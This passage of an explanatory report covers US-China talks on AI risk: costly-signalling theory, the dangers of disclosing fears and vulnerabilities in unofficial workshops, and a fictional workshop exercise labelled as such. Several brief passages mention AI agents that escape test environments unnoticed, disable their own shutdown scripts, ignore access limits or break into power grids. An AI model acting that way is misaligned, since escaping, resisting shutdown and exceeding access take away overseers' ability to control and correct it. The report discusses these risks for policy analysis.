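His own wording also varied, from "any military decisions" to a "major military operation". The second phrase would leave out many smaller decisions. One question raised in the Czech article is whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

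Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council in Washington, told VOA why such details matter. He thinks China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he says, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A person would still be involved but might approve everything. Liao is an outside expert describing what he expects armies to do, so his fear does not show what either president said.

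In his television interview, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He clearly expressed fear of China, but to American television viewers after returning home. Nothing he said shows that he or Trump explained this fear to Xi in those terms or asked Xi to respond.

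### The session due in November

The Taiwanese United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the official dialogue was due on 27 November. If it took place, neither government appears to have published an account by early December. A delay would not necessarily mean that the talks had failed, since officials might have needed more time to agree on an agenda, which is the kind of preparation Hass had asked for.

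Three days before the planned date of the talks, the law professor Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next question to discuss was what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said he expected to exchange methods of testing models before release, so the talks could realistically cover that question. Exchanging methods would still leave each government free to decide whether to require any tests.

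The governments' short descriptions of the dialogue mention risks and benefits in general, but not cheating, containment or the pace of AI development, the subjects on which Americans and Chinese most distrust each other. Negotiators often leave such subjects out of public statements, so the omission is poor evidence of what people said in private.

On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, addressed the Chinese fear of containment. He said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific.

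At a Richard Nixon Foundation event in Washington, Colby said he thought the Chinese understood that Americans were "not trying to put their hands around our throats". He was describing American policy as a whole and did not single out AI. Only the Chinese could say whether he was right about them, and a Chinese listener had reason to doubt him because the US government had tightened chip controls and proposed new tariffs on Chinese goods in the preceding two weeks. The Hong Kong news site HK01, in *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*, expects Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

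## How can a listener tell a real fear from a bargaining claim?

A listener can seldom tell a real fear from a bargaining claim by the words alone, because a rival who only wants a concession has good reason to sound frightened. The listener can learn more by comparing the statement with other evidence, such as what the speaker's side writes for its own people and what it would accept as reassurance.

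### Why words alone carry little information

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments fight when some bargain would usually have left both sides better off. Part of his answer is that each government knows things its rival does not, such as how strong its army is and what it would fight for, and cannot simply tell the rival. It wants to avoid a war, but it also wants good terms. It may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions, or hide that willingness to avoid looking like the aggressor. It may also hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise.

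In Fearon's model, one state can seize part of what it disputes with another, which must then fight or give way. Before the seizure, the second state can announce what it would fight for, without risking or giving up anything. If the first state took less whenever it heard a tough announcement, every state in the second's position would make one, including those that would back down. The first state would learn nothing from the announcement, so it does best to ignore it.

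German leaders did much the same in July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Berlin expected Russia to say this whether or not it was true.

Fearon was writing about threats to fight, but a stated fear is harder to interpret because it can serve two purposes. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) distinguishes bargaining, where a state exaggerates how far its aims conflict with its rival's, from reassurance, where it understates the conflict to avoid opposition. A Chinese official who says that chip controls frighten Beijing is asking for relief from them and also presenting China as the defensive side. An American who says he fears Chinese cheating is asking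 for inspections and also explaining why his own country will not slow down.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, shows how much a listener should learn from such a statement. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a rival seeks only security or that it wants to expand. He expects 90 percent of security-seekers to say they feel threatened, but also 70 percent of expansionists. After hearing the statement, he should put the chance that the rival seeks only security at:

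(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56 percent

He started at 50 percent, so he has learned very little. Now suppose the speaker has to give something up to make the statement, and only 60 percent of security-seekers and 10 percent of expansionists would make it. The same formula gives 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86 percent. Fewer security-seekers would make this statement, but it is much better evidence because so few expansionists would.

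A more suspicious listener ends up with lower figures:

| Estimate before the statement | After the cheap statement | After the costly statement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 86% |
| 20% | 24% | 60% |

Silence does not rule out that the other side is a security-seeker. In the costly case, 40 percent of security-seekers say nothing, so a listener who began with a 50 percent estimate that the other side is one should lower it to 31 percent after hearing nothing.

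These numbers are invented, and a real listener would have to guess them. The calculation is still useful because the listener has to consider how often a rival with worse intentions would say the same thing. It estimates what the rival wants, but it doesn't show whether the fear is real. Some expansionists who say they feel threatened are telling the truth, as Khrushchev would have been if he had told Kennedy that he feared an invasion of Cuba.

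### What a listener can check

Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can easily send whatever its intentions, from indices. The profile *Robert Jervis* describes an index as evidence of future behaviour that involves too much sacrifice, or is too much a part of the government's nature, to be a pose. A statement in a workshop is a signal, so the listener should look for indices that support it.

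A listener can begin with what people on the speaker's side write for each other. In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng warned Chinese military readers that an army that fell behind in AI might never catch up. He was not bargaining with Americans, so an American who hears the same fear in a workshop has some reason to think it wasn't invented for the occasion. But writers also want things from a home audience, such as funding for engineers or votes for politicians, so a fear is more convincing in a document where stating it gains the writer nothing. The absence of a fear from public texts proves little. Soviet leaders, for example, opposed limits on missile defence in public while privately asking about them.

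The listener can also ask what the speaker loses by stating his fear. Yoder points out that a credible signal has to harm a dishonest sender but need not harm an honest one. A leader who makes a public promise, for example, suffers only if he breaks it, while a government that scraps weapons loses them at once, whatever its intentions. Admitting a weakness can be harmful too, as with the remark Edelman heard from Beijing that China's government could not keep up with AI. The speaker may also suffer at home for his candour.

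A facilitator can ask participants to rank their fears, which makes them give up a little bargaining leverage. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that says one issue matters more to it weakens its claim on the other, so its rival can learn something from the ranking. In the 1960s, American officials acknowledged that they would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made their commitment to Berlin more believable. Similarly, a Chinese participant who says he worries more about losing access to chips than about joint testing of AI models has weakened his own case against joint testing.

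In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager gives another reason why a listener can sometimes learn from what a government says. A threat can damage relations on matters far beyond the dispute, so a government that cares little about the dispute has reason not to make one. By the same logic, a complaint that endangers a useful relationship is stronger evidence of a real fear than one that everybody expects.

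Rankings are less reliable as evidence of how far a rival's ambitions go, because a hostile state wants others to think it cares only about things that matter little to them. In the 1930s Nazi Germany said it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Yoder finds similar ambiguity in China's claims in the South China Sea, which could reflect a desire for natural resources, national pride, military power or control of shipping. Resources and pride would matter much less to Washington than military power or control of shipping.

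Behaviour is usually better evidence than words. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, gave American think-tank staff and members of the public scenarios about an imaginary, non-democratic rising power. Both groups generally felt less threatened when its foreign aid and investment supported the existing international order than when its leaders said they were satisfied with that order. Words added reassurance when they matched the behaviour. Rival governments may therefore gain something by explaining a reassuring step as well as taking it, although responses to an imaginary country are only a rough guide to how Americans would judge China.

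A state's behaviour helps a listener tell whether its fear is real only if a state with other motives would act differently. China is building its own chips, as a country that feared losing foreign supplies would, but so might an ambitious country that expected no such loss. Cooperation can also mislead. Yoder notes that a rising state with hostile aims has reason to cooperate while it is weak, so American observers in the early 2000s could not tell whether China's cooperation would last.

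Finally, the listener can ask what would reduce the fear, and then suggest a way to address it without granting the concession the speaker wants. Israel gave up the whole Sinai in return for demilitarisation and other terms. It would have been much less likely to accept this deal if it had wanted the land for its own sake and used security as an excuse.

Suppose a Chinese participant says he opposes joint testing because American intelligence could use it to study Chinese companies. An American could propose that each country test its own models and that they exchange only their testing methods. If the Chinese participant shows interest, the fear of spying was probably a real reason for his objection. If he immediately raises a different objection, he may have wanted to avoid testing all along. But he may also have a second fear, such as having to follow rules that Americans wrote, so the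 American should ask about the new objection before dismissing the first.

These checks are more useful together, provided they draw on separate evidence. If four officials repeat the same sentence from a leader's speech, the listener still has only one piece of evidence.

### How large should a reassuring step be?

If actions persuade better than words, a frightened government has to decide how much to risk on its first action. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this decision with a game that Yoder and Haynes later tested in a laboratory (*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020).

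Two players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate, and then choose again in a second round. Benign players have the preferences of the Stag Hunt and would rather cooperate than cheat a partner who cooperates. Hostile players have those of the Prisoner's Dilemma and would rather cheat. Neither knows which kind the other is, so each uses the first round to judge what to do in the second. What a player learns depends on the first round's stakes:

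- If they are very low, hostile players cooperate too, hoping to cheat in the second round when more is at stake.
- If they are very high, even benign players are afraid to cooperate.
- In between, benign players cooperate and hostile ones take the immediate gain, so each player can tell which kind the other is.

Kydd argues that this middle range always exists. Both kinds of player lose equally when a partner cheats them, but only hostile players prefer cheating, so benign players are always more willing to take the risk. He concludes that two states that want only security can reassure each other however distrustful they are at first, though greater distrust means they have to start with smaller stakes.

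Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. They told players that the chance of meeting a benign partner was one third, one half or two thirds. At the lowest stakes, benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. Players also trusted a partner more when the partner had made a riskier move, as Kydd had predicted.

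But they cooperated much less than he expected. Even under the best conditions, with high initial trust and middling stakes, pairs of benign players both cooperated in the second round only 54 percent of the time. When trust was low, such pairs failed 60 to 80 percent of the time at middling stakes. Among benign players who would have gained on average by cooperating first, those who refused were worse at judging their partner's type, guessing correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

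The players could not talk to each other, so the experiment does not show whether explaining a move would have helped. Officials may also reason more carefully than students playing for a dollar. Still, the results give reason to doubt that one reassuring gesture will overcome deep distrust.

By Kydd's reasoning, a government could start by telling its rival about an AI accident that the rival had not discovered. The disclosure would embarrass the government but not endanger the country.

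### Listeners who have already made up their minds

Even a good signal can fail if the listener has stopped revising their views. In a large experiment published in 2025, Kertzer and three colleagues compared how individuals and groups judged an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates of resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less when they received new information. The researchers suggest that in small groups, first impressions may matter more than any later signal, even a costly one.

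The experiment measured judgements of resolve, so applying it to fear involves some guesswork. But members of a delegation usually discuss the other side among themselves before they meet it. If they settle on a view then, what they hear at the meeting may do little to change it. Each member could write down a private estimate before that discussion and revise it after hearing the other side.

Experience does not guarantee an open mind. In an earlier study by Kertzer and two colleagues, how credible members of the Israeli parliament found costly signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines a related problem, overconfidence, using more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials. An official who feels certain that a Chinese colleague is bluffing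 should not treat that feeling as evidence.

### Does meeting face to face help?

Some scholars think Fearon's argument leaves out what people learn from each other in person. Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch* (2012), argue that leaders rely on their impressions of a counterpart to judge his sincerity. Marcus Holmes, one of Kertzer's co-authors in the group experiment, goes further in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), arguing that people's brains partly simulate what they see another person do and feel, which lets them pick up intentions that a written message would not convey.

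Leaders who judged a rival's sincerity in person have been both right and wrong. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him, and Gorbachev went on to sign and carry out deep arms cuts. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing that Hitler would keep his word. Six months later Hitler broke the agreement they had signed at Munich. These cases support Hall and Yarhi-Milo's claim that leaders use personal impressions, but they do not show that these impressions are usually right.

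Experiments on lying give more reason for doubt. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many studies in 2006 and found that people, on average, recognised 61 percent of true statements as true but also believed 53 percent of lies. By Bayes' rule, a listener who starts at even odds that a speaker is honest, and then gets an impression of honesty, should raise his estimate only to about 54 percent. This is a smaller increase than the one from the easily made statement in the earlier example.

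Holmes could fairly reply that a workshop is very different from these studies, in which people often judged short recordings of strangers who had little at stake. Workshop participants spend days together, and some meet again for years. They can ask follow-up questions and notice when a story changes. This is a good argument for meeting, but much of the benefit comes from questioning the speaker, not from reading his face. Tone is also harder to judge through an interpreter.

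### Sincere people who do not speak for their state

A listener who correctly judges that a speaker is sincere can still be wrong about the speaker's government. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, that the Soviet Union would not put missiles that could reach the United States in Cuba. Dobrynin later wrote that Moscow had not told even him about the missiles.

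The risk is greater in unofficial talks because the participants hold no office and may not know what their leaders think. The Chinese scientists who signed warnings about losing control of AI probably meant what they signed, but their signatures don't show that anyone in the Politburo agreed. Suppose an American is 90 percent sure that a Chinese scientist's fear is sincere and thinks that, if it is, there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese leaders share it. The chance that the fear is both sincere and shared by the leaders is then only 54 percent.

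Listeners can reduce this uncertainty by asking whose fear the speaker is describing and how he knows about it. "I worry about this", "my institute worries about this" and "the leadership worries about this" are different claims, and the last needs the most support. A speaker can describe his leaders' fear accurately without sharing it. A Chinese economist who thinks his government exaggerates the danger of containment may still know what it expects Washington to do. If he sounds unconvinced, an American listener could wrongly conclude that nobody in Beijing is afraid.

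## What are the risks of disclosing fears and vulnerabilities to a rival?

When a participant honestly tells a rival what his country fears, the rival may use it against his country, and people at home may punish the participant for saying it. How much he can harm his country depends largely on whether he discloses a fear or a vulnerability.

### Fears and vulnerabilities

A participant who says "we worry about depending on your chips" discloses a fear. If he explains which system would fail without the chips, and how, he discloses a vulnerability. He can also describe a general type of failure that many systems share.

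| What he discloses | Example | What a hostile listener gains |
|---|---|---|
| A fear | "We worry that an AI agent could disrupt our power supply" | A hint about where pressure would hurt |
| A class of failure | "AI agents sometimes ignore limits on what they may access" | A problem to look for, including in his own systems |
| A vulnerability | Which control system an agent could enter, and by what route | A target and a way to attack it |

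Disclosing a vulnerability is far more dangerous than disclosing a fear. Rivals have often guessed the fear already, and some fears are public, as when Chinese officials complain about chip controls. But rivals may not know that a particular system is weak, and once they learn this, they can attack it. The information stays useful until someone repairs the system. A listener who means no harm today may use it after relations get worse, or a thief may take it from the listener's files.

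Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, write that participants in unofficial talks could reveal too much about their country's AI. Some might do so deliberately, believing it builds trust. Others might do so by accident, because it is hard to discuss where a country is investing in research without hinting at what it can already do.

Follow-up questions increase the second danger. A listener who wants to know whether a fear is real will ask what it is based on, and the most convincing answer may be the name of a system that nearly failed. Speakers have to be free to say they can't go into detail, even though this makes them less convincing.

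### Using a fear to apply pressure

In a documented proposal from March 1962, American planners suggested exploiting Cubans' fear of invasion by provoking them with a fake threat. Cuban leaders had been warning of an invasion in public, so the planners did not need a private dialogue to learn of this fear.

Governments can usually learn a rival's main fears from speeches and newspapers, so workshop participants add little risk by repeating them. Participants reveal more when they rank their fears, although a ranking also helps a listener acting in good faith. For example, a Chinese participant who says that losing chipmaking equipment would hurt more than losing chips has told American officials which export control to tighten.

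The speaker can make pressure less attractive by explaining how his country would respond. If he expects tighter controls to bring more money for Chinese equipment makers, he can say so when he discloses the fear.

### What intelligence services can collect

In January 1979 Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, met a Chinese physicist at a banquet in Washington. When the physicist asked about his interests, Agnew replied "defense science". Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, identifies the physicist as Wang Ganchang, who, unknown to Agnew, had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb.

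The dinner led to an invitation to China. Agnew went in 1980, after leaving Los Alamos, and his hosts asked him to come again. He agreed on the condition that he could see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and became the first Westerner to visit it. He said he came as a private citizen. He walked through the tunnels, told the Chinese staff that he was interested in geology, and took home pieces of rock from their drilling. American specialists wanted to know about the ground there because it affects how strongly a nuclear test registers on distant seismometers.

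The Chinese staff let Agnew take the rock and may have thought it harmless, but an unofficial visit still gave American weapons specialists something they had been unable to get. Agnew's visit is also a useful correction for Americans who think only China collects intelligence. Hecker, who later directed Los Alamos himself, rejects the common American belief that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft, and thinks it underestimates what Chinese scientists could do on their own. He spent much of his career on such exchanges, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

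The institution that hosts a meeting can also make intelligence collection easier. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met near Beijing for an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting, it took place at a centre run by China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center, which co-hosted it. There is no sign that anyone recorded the talks, but visitors to a state-run building should assume that someone could, and Chinese visitors may reasonably assume the same in Washington. In 1987 the KGB listened in on Andrei Sakharov's conversation with two Americans even in his own flat.

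A government can find out what was said in a workshop by asking its own citizens who attended. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) points out that Soviet members of the committee that ran the conferences had direct links to the Kremlin. Those links made it risky to share secrets with them, but also made them worth talking to, because they could tell Soviet leaders why Americans feared a missile shield.

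### Punishment at home

Scholars use the term "re-entry" for a participant's return to a public or government that did not share the experience. According to Saunders and colleagues, people in unofficial talks try to absorb the other side's perspective and may change in ways that "can seem to bring them closer to the adversary". Colleagues at home may see only that the participant has started to explain the enemy's point of view.

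American scientists who attended the Pugwash conferences met this suspicion in Congress. In 1961 the staff of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page analysis of the conferences, and a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists printed its fifteen conclusions. The staff described the Soviet delegates as disciplined Communists with far more political, diplomatic and military experience than the Americans, who came merely as individual scientists. The staff also thought the conferences tended to weaken the Americans' will to resist Soviet aggression. The subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) returned to Soviet attempts to influence the meetings.

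The subcommittee also targeted individuals. In June 1960 it ordered the chemist Linus Pauling to name the scientists who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear tests. According to an earlier newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, 11,021 scientists from 49 countries had signed it. Pauling refused, risking a contempt charge. The petition was separate from Pugwash, but scientists considering going to Pugwash could see what might happen to them.

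Some of the accusations were accurate. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did choose the Soviet delegates, and Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who paid for the first conference, was openly sympathetic to Soviet policies. To make themselves harder to discredit, the organisers did not ask Eaton to fund the 1959 conference in Austria, and they declined even his secretarial help for the next one, in Moscow. They also invited Western scientists with a range of political views, including some with ties to government.

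This seems to have worked fairly well. Kraft and Sachse find that Western governments began to take Pugwash seriously after its 1960 Moscow conference and sent advisers to later meetings. Jerome Wiesner, who was in Moscow, became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Public attacks could damage a scientist's reputation without ending his influence.

In Iran, people linked to unofficial exchanges have gone to prison. Haleh Esfandiari, an Iranian-American, ran the Middle East programme at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington that invited Iranians to its conferences. While she was visiting her mother in Tehran, officials stopped her from leaving and questioned her for weeks about the centre's work. They jailed her in May 2007, and she spent 105 days in Evin prison before her release on bail. Iran's intelligence ministry accused the centre of building networks to bring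 about a "soft" revolution. Also in May 2007, Iran arrested Kian Tajbakhsh, an Iranian-American urban planner who had consulted for the Open Society Institute, an American foundation.

Esfandiari had mostly organised ordinary conferences, which were much less sensitive than a confidential workshop with officials' advisers. An organiser cannot promise safety to someone who lives or has family in a country whose government may treat the meeting itself as a crime.

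In early 2025 the Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by the Taipei Times (2025). The authorities worried that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also worried that the United States could have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018.

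The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the two governments did not immediately comment. GZERO Media (2025) described the advice as warnings from local officials and said there was no formal ban. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that people who did travel had to report in detail on whom they had met. A Chinese specialist at a workshop abroad may therefore have to choose his words for both the Americans in front of him and the officials who will question him later.

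### Leaks and hostile readings

Participants speak more freely when they expect their words to stay private, so leaked remarks can do more harm than public ones. In January 2011, Al Jazeera published about 1,600 confidential documents from a decade of Israeli-Palestinian negotiations. They showed that Palestinian negotiators had offered to let Israel keep most of its settlements in East Jerusalem. Many Palestinians accused the negotiators of betrayal, and the chief negotiator, Saeb Erekat, offered his resignation after an inquiry traced the leak to his office.

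These were official talks about concessions, so the papers were more inflammatory than a list of fears would have been. They did not harden everyone, and some Israeli commentators took them as proof that Israel had had a partner for peace. But a leak from an AI workshop could harden the American and Chinese publics at once. Suppose an American participant admits in private that Washington would keep its chip controls even if China's army never used the chips. Chinese newspapers could present this as proof that Washington wants to contain China, while American politicians attacked the speaker for helping Beijing. The reactions to Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026 suggest that each public would notice the part it found most hurtful.

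Even if nothing leaks, hearing a rival's fears can confirm a listener's worst suspicions. The Washington Examiner, for example, took Lieberthal and Wang's study of distrust as a reason to be warier of China. Speakers can lower this risk by also saying what would reassure them, because a fear stated without a remedy sounds much more like hostility.

### Why AI safety findings are sensitive

Americans who oppose agreements with China often cite the danger of leaks. The danger is real for some safety research because a finding that helps make a system safer can also help make it more capable or more harmful.

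Suppose a laboratory tests whether its AI model can break into computer networks, and finds that the model succeeds much more often when testers give it a particular kind of instruction. A researcher who describes this result to a rival reveals how capable the model is and a method for getting better results from other models. Sharing the test itself would also give anyone who wanted to build a hacking model a way to measure progress.

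Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give an example of the second problem. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The phrase is equally useful to a tester who wants to know the worst a model can do and to someone who only wants a better model. Safety techniques can have the same double effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model both easier to control and a better product.

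Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research that rivals could work on together. They consider verification and writing shared protocols less risky than joint evaluations and shared computing infrastructure. Verification checks a claim that a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used, and writing protocols mostly records what both sides already know. But some evaluations are fairly safe, such as testing whether a model gives false or biased answers, and some verification is not, because an inspector in a data centre could learn about its security. The ranking is based on reasoning about each area, since there is little experience to test it against.

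Finding out how advanced a rival's AI is could also speed up or slow down a race. Guest and Williams describe two mathematical models with different results. In the older model, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in the newer one this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Both models rest on strong assumptions, such as treating an AI developer as a single rational actor, so the effect on racing is a weaker reason for secrecy than the risk of helping an attacker.

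### Safeguards and their limits

The oldest safeguard is the non-attribution rule, which Kelman also used. Kraft and Sachse describe how Pugwash used it to make confidentiality a habit, so that scientists felt able to discuss politically sensitive subjects. But the rule leaves the rival free to use what he hears, and it protects a speaker poorly if only three people from his country attended or if his own government makes him report. Critics can also hold the secrecy against the meetings. The Senate staff complained of a "veil" around Pugwash and noted that its full proceedings had gone to Khrushchev but had never been published in the United States.

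Participants can also clear what they plan to say with their government or employer. This makes later punishment less likely and gives a reviewer a chance to spot a dangerous detail. The reviewer has to understand AI, because most existing checks, such as having academics look up a foreign partner on a sanctions list, were not designed for it. Clearance cannot cover every follow-up question, and it tends to make people sound like officials. It also may not protect them from a later government that sees the meeting differently.

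A third safeguard is to discuss types of failure without discussing particular systems. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Americans may be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting with China than technical matters. Under this rule, a participant could say that an agent left its test environment and went unnoticed for two days, but not how it got out. The two sides could then compare how they would respond, though an engineer might not learn enough to prevent the same escape. General statements are also easier to make up than detailed ones.

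Rivals can also disclose a little at a time, each waiting for the other to respond before sharing more. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the plane before the flight, so each government knew roughly how much the others would see. In an AI workshop, each side could describe one past accident whose cause it had already fixed, and describe a second only after the other side had shared one.

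However, two disclosures that look equal may differ in value. When two laboratories tell each other about their accidents, the one with the weaker model may learn much more than it reveals. As in Kydd's game, a hostile participant may also match small disclosures while waiting for a large one. An exchange also may not survive a worsening relationship. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

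Finally, the group can agree on what each participant may report at home, preferably by writing a short summary together before leaving. Chinese participants may be under orders to report everything, in which case they could not keep a promise of silence without disobeying. It is better for everyone to say at the start what they will have to report, so that the others can decide how much to tell them.

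Even together, these rules will not keep information from a determined government, so participants should say only what they could accept the rival's government knowing. They can still share most of their fears, because that government is supposed to hear about them.

### The cost of silence

Keeping quiet has risks too, though they are harder to document because there is no record of warnings that were never given. In October 1962 the American military chiefs recommended invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet warheads were already there. The Soviet Union had good reason to hide the warheads' locations, but hiding their presence made an attack on them more likely.

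Sharing can also make both rivals safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. RAND adds that earlier contact between experts can be critical to such cooperation, so governments that avoid contact now may find it harder to cooperate when they need to.

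Hecker says cooperation with the United States helped China build a modern system of nuclear regulation and guard its nuclear materials better. He also acknowledges that China is becoming nearly equal to the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. A sceptic could argue that the exchanges contributed to China's weapons progress too. Hecker believes Chinese scientists would have built the weapons anyway, but this is hard to test.

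A government has more to gain than lose by discussing a fear it has already expressed in public. The rival learns little that wasn't already available, whereas silence would leave the rival to guess the reasons for the fear, and the experiments on perspective-taking suggest that such guesses will often be wrong. The participant who speaks may still risk prison, and an organiser has no right to decide that someone else should take that risk, even if the organiser thinks the disclosure would be good for both countries.

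Vulnerabilities are usually best kept out of the workshop. The strongest case for disclosing one is when both countries share it, such as a flaw in open-source software that American and Chinese hospitals both use. If the Americans find the flaw and say nothing, Chinese hospitals remain exposed, as do any American hospitals that have not fixed it. But describing it in a meeting before a fix exists would give every listener a way to attack. Security researchers handle this by telling the software's maintainers first and publishing the details once a fix is available, and the two governments could do the same.

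## What would a workshop exercise on AI fears look like?

This illustrative exercise is set in early December 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami. The participants, their words and the table they produce are fictional, but the policies they discuss are real.

Three Americans and three Chinese take part. All of them work on AI policy, and none holds office. There are two facilitators, one already known to each delegation. The group has two days to examine two positions on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models:

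- American: "No limits on frontier AI without verification."
- Chinese: "No safety agreement while chip controls stand."

Participants settle beforehand what they may disclose and what they must report at home. During the meeting, nobody may offer to trade one position for the other.

### Step 1: Describe how the other side's move looks

Each delegation chooses a recent move by the other country and writes a short account of how the move looked in its own country. Before they exchange accounts, all six participants privately guess what the other side has written.

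The Chinese choose the rule of 16 November, which restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres:

> "Your government announced this rule on the day your president left to meet ours. It covers our companies because they are Chinese, whether or not they work for the army. A committee chairman in your Congress called us your 'foremost enemy'. We concluded that you want to keep China behind in AI, whatever we use it for. We expect you to cut off chipmaking equipment next, so we are building our own as fast as we can."

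The chairman is John Moolenaar, and the phrase comes from the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The prediction about equipment also has some basis. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Senate proposals would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

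The Americans write about a change in Chinese policy. Chinese companies have usually let anyone download their models, but Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that Beijing is moving towards restricting the most capable ones to approved users.

> "We used to be able to download your best models and test them. Now your government wants to close them. Our agencies accuse six of your companies of copying our models. We concluded that you are studying our systems while hiding yours. If you signed a limit and broke it, we might find out only after you had overtaken us. So we plan to keep going until we can check."

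The listeners may ask questions but may not defend their governments yet.

### Step 2: Restate it until the other side agrees

An American participant begins, "You object to the rule because it will cost your companies money." The Chinese participants reject this because they could say the same about a tariff. He tries again, "You think we would keep these controls even if your army never used the chips, because we want to stay ahead of you. You expect us to target your equipment next." They accept this.

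A Chinese participant then says, "You want inspectors because you think our officials are liars." The Americans reply that they would want to check any rival's promise when so much depended on it. They accept her second attempt, "You are afraid of stopping while we carry on in secret, and of finding out too late."

Each side also says when the other's view would be right. The American says, "You would be right about us if we refused to sell chips even to a company whose work we could monitor from start to finish." The Chinese participant says, "You would be right about us if we had large data centres that we left out of a declaration."

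### Step 3: Trace each position to an interest and a fear

The facilitators ask each delegation what could go wrong if it gave up its position, which brings out the fear. They also ask what it would need in order to give up that position safely, which brings out the interest.

The Americans fear that China would secretly break a limit and overtake them. They would need to learn of a violation within weeks. Inspection is one way to do that, but there may be others.

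The Chinese fear that a safety agreement would hold them at today's level while the United States kept cutting off their supply of chips. They would need computing power that the United States could not take away whenever relations worsened.

One American then admits that perfect inspections would not persuade him to sell China the best chips, because he fears what its army could do with them. The group lists falling behind as a separate fear.

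At this point the Chinese participants can explain why their government wants to close its best models. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese leaders fear the United States could use advanced models to attack Chinese networks. American officials restricted foreign access to American models partly because they feared the same from China. The American participants can recognise their own government's reasoning in this explanation, although it doesn't prove that Beijing has nothing to hide.

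Finally, the facilitators ask, "If the other country did not exist, what would still worry you about AI?" An American and a Chinese participant both describe loss of control, the American citing the attack on Hugging Face and the Chinese participant citing agents that disable their own shutdown scripts.

Another Chinese participant adds, "If one of your agents got into our power grid, we would assume you had sent it." Xiao raises the same worry in *Beyond the AI Race* and thinks the speed of AI systems would leave governments less time to find out what had happened.

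### Step 4: Name what would change your mind

For each fear, the people who hold it write down in advance one observation that would lessen it and one that would confirm it, so that nobody can later reinterpret events to fit what they already believed.

Suppose an American proposes "Washington sells China more advanced chips" as an observation that would lessen the fear of containment. He notes that CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports Trump's suggestion that sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could be allowed in two or three years. Trump meant once the chips were no longer the most advanced, and a Chinese participant replies that a government determined to keep China in second place could also allow such sales. The group replaces the suggestion with licences for current chips.

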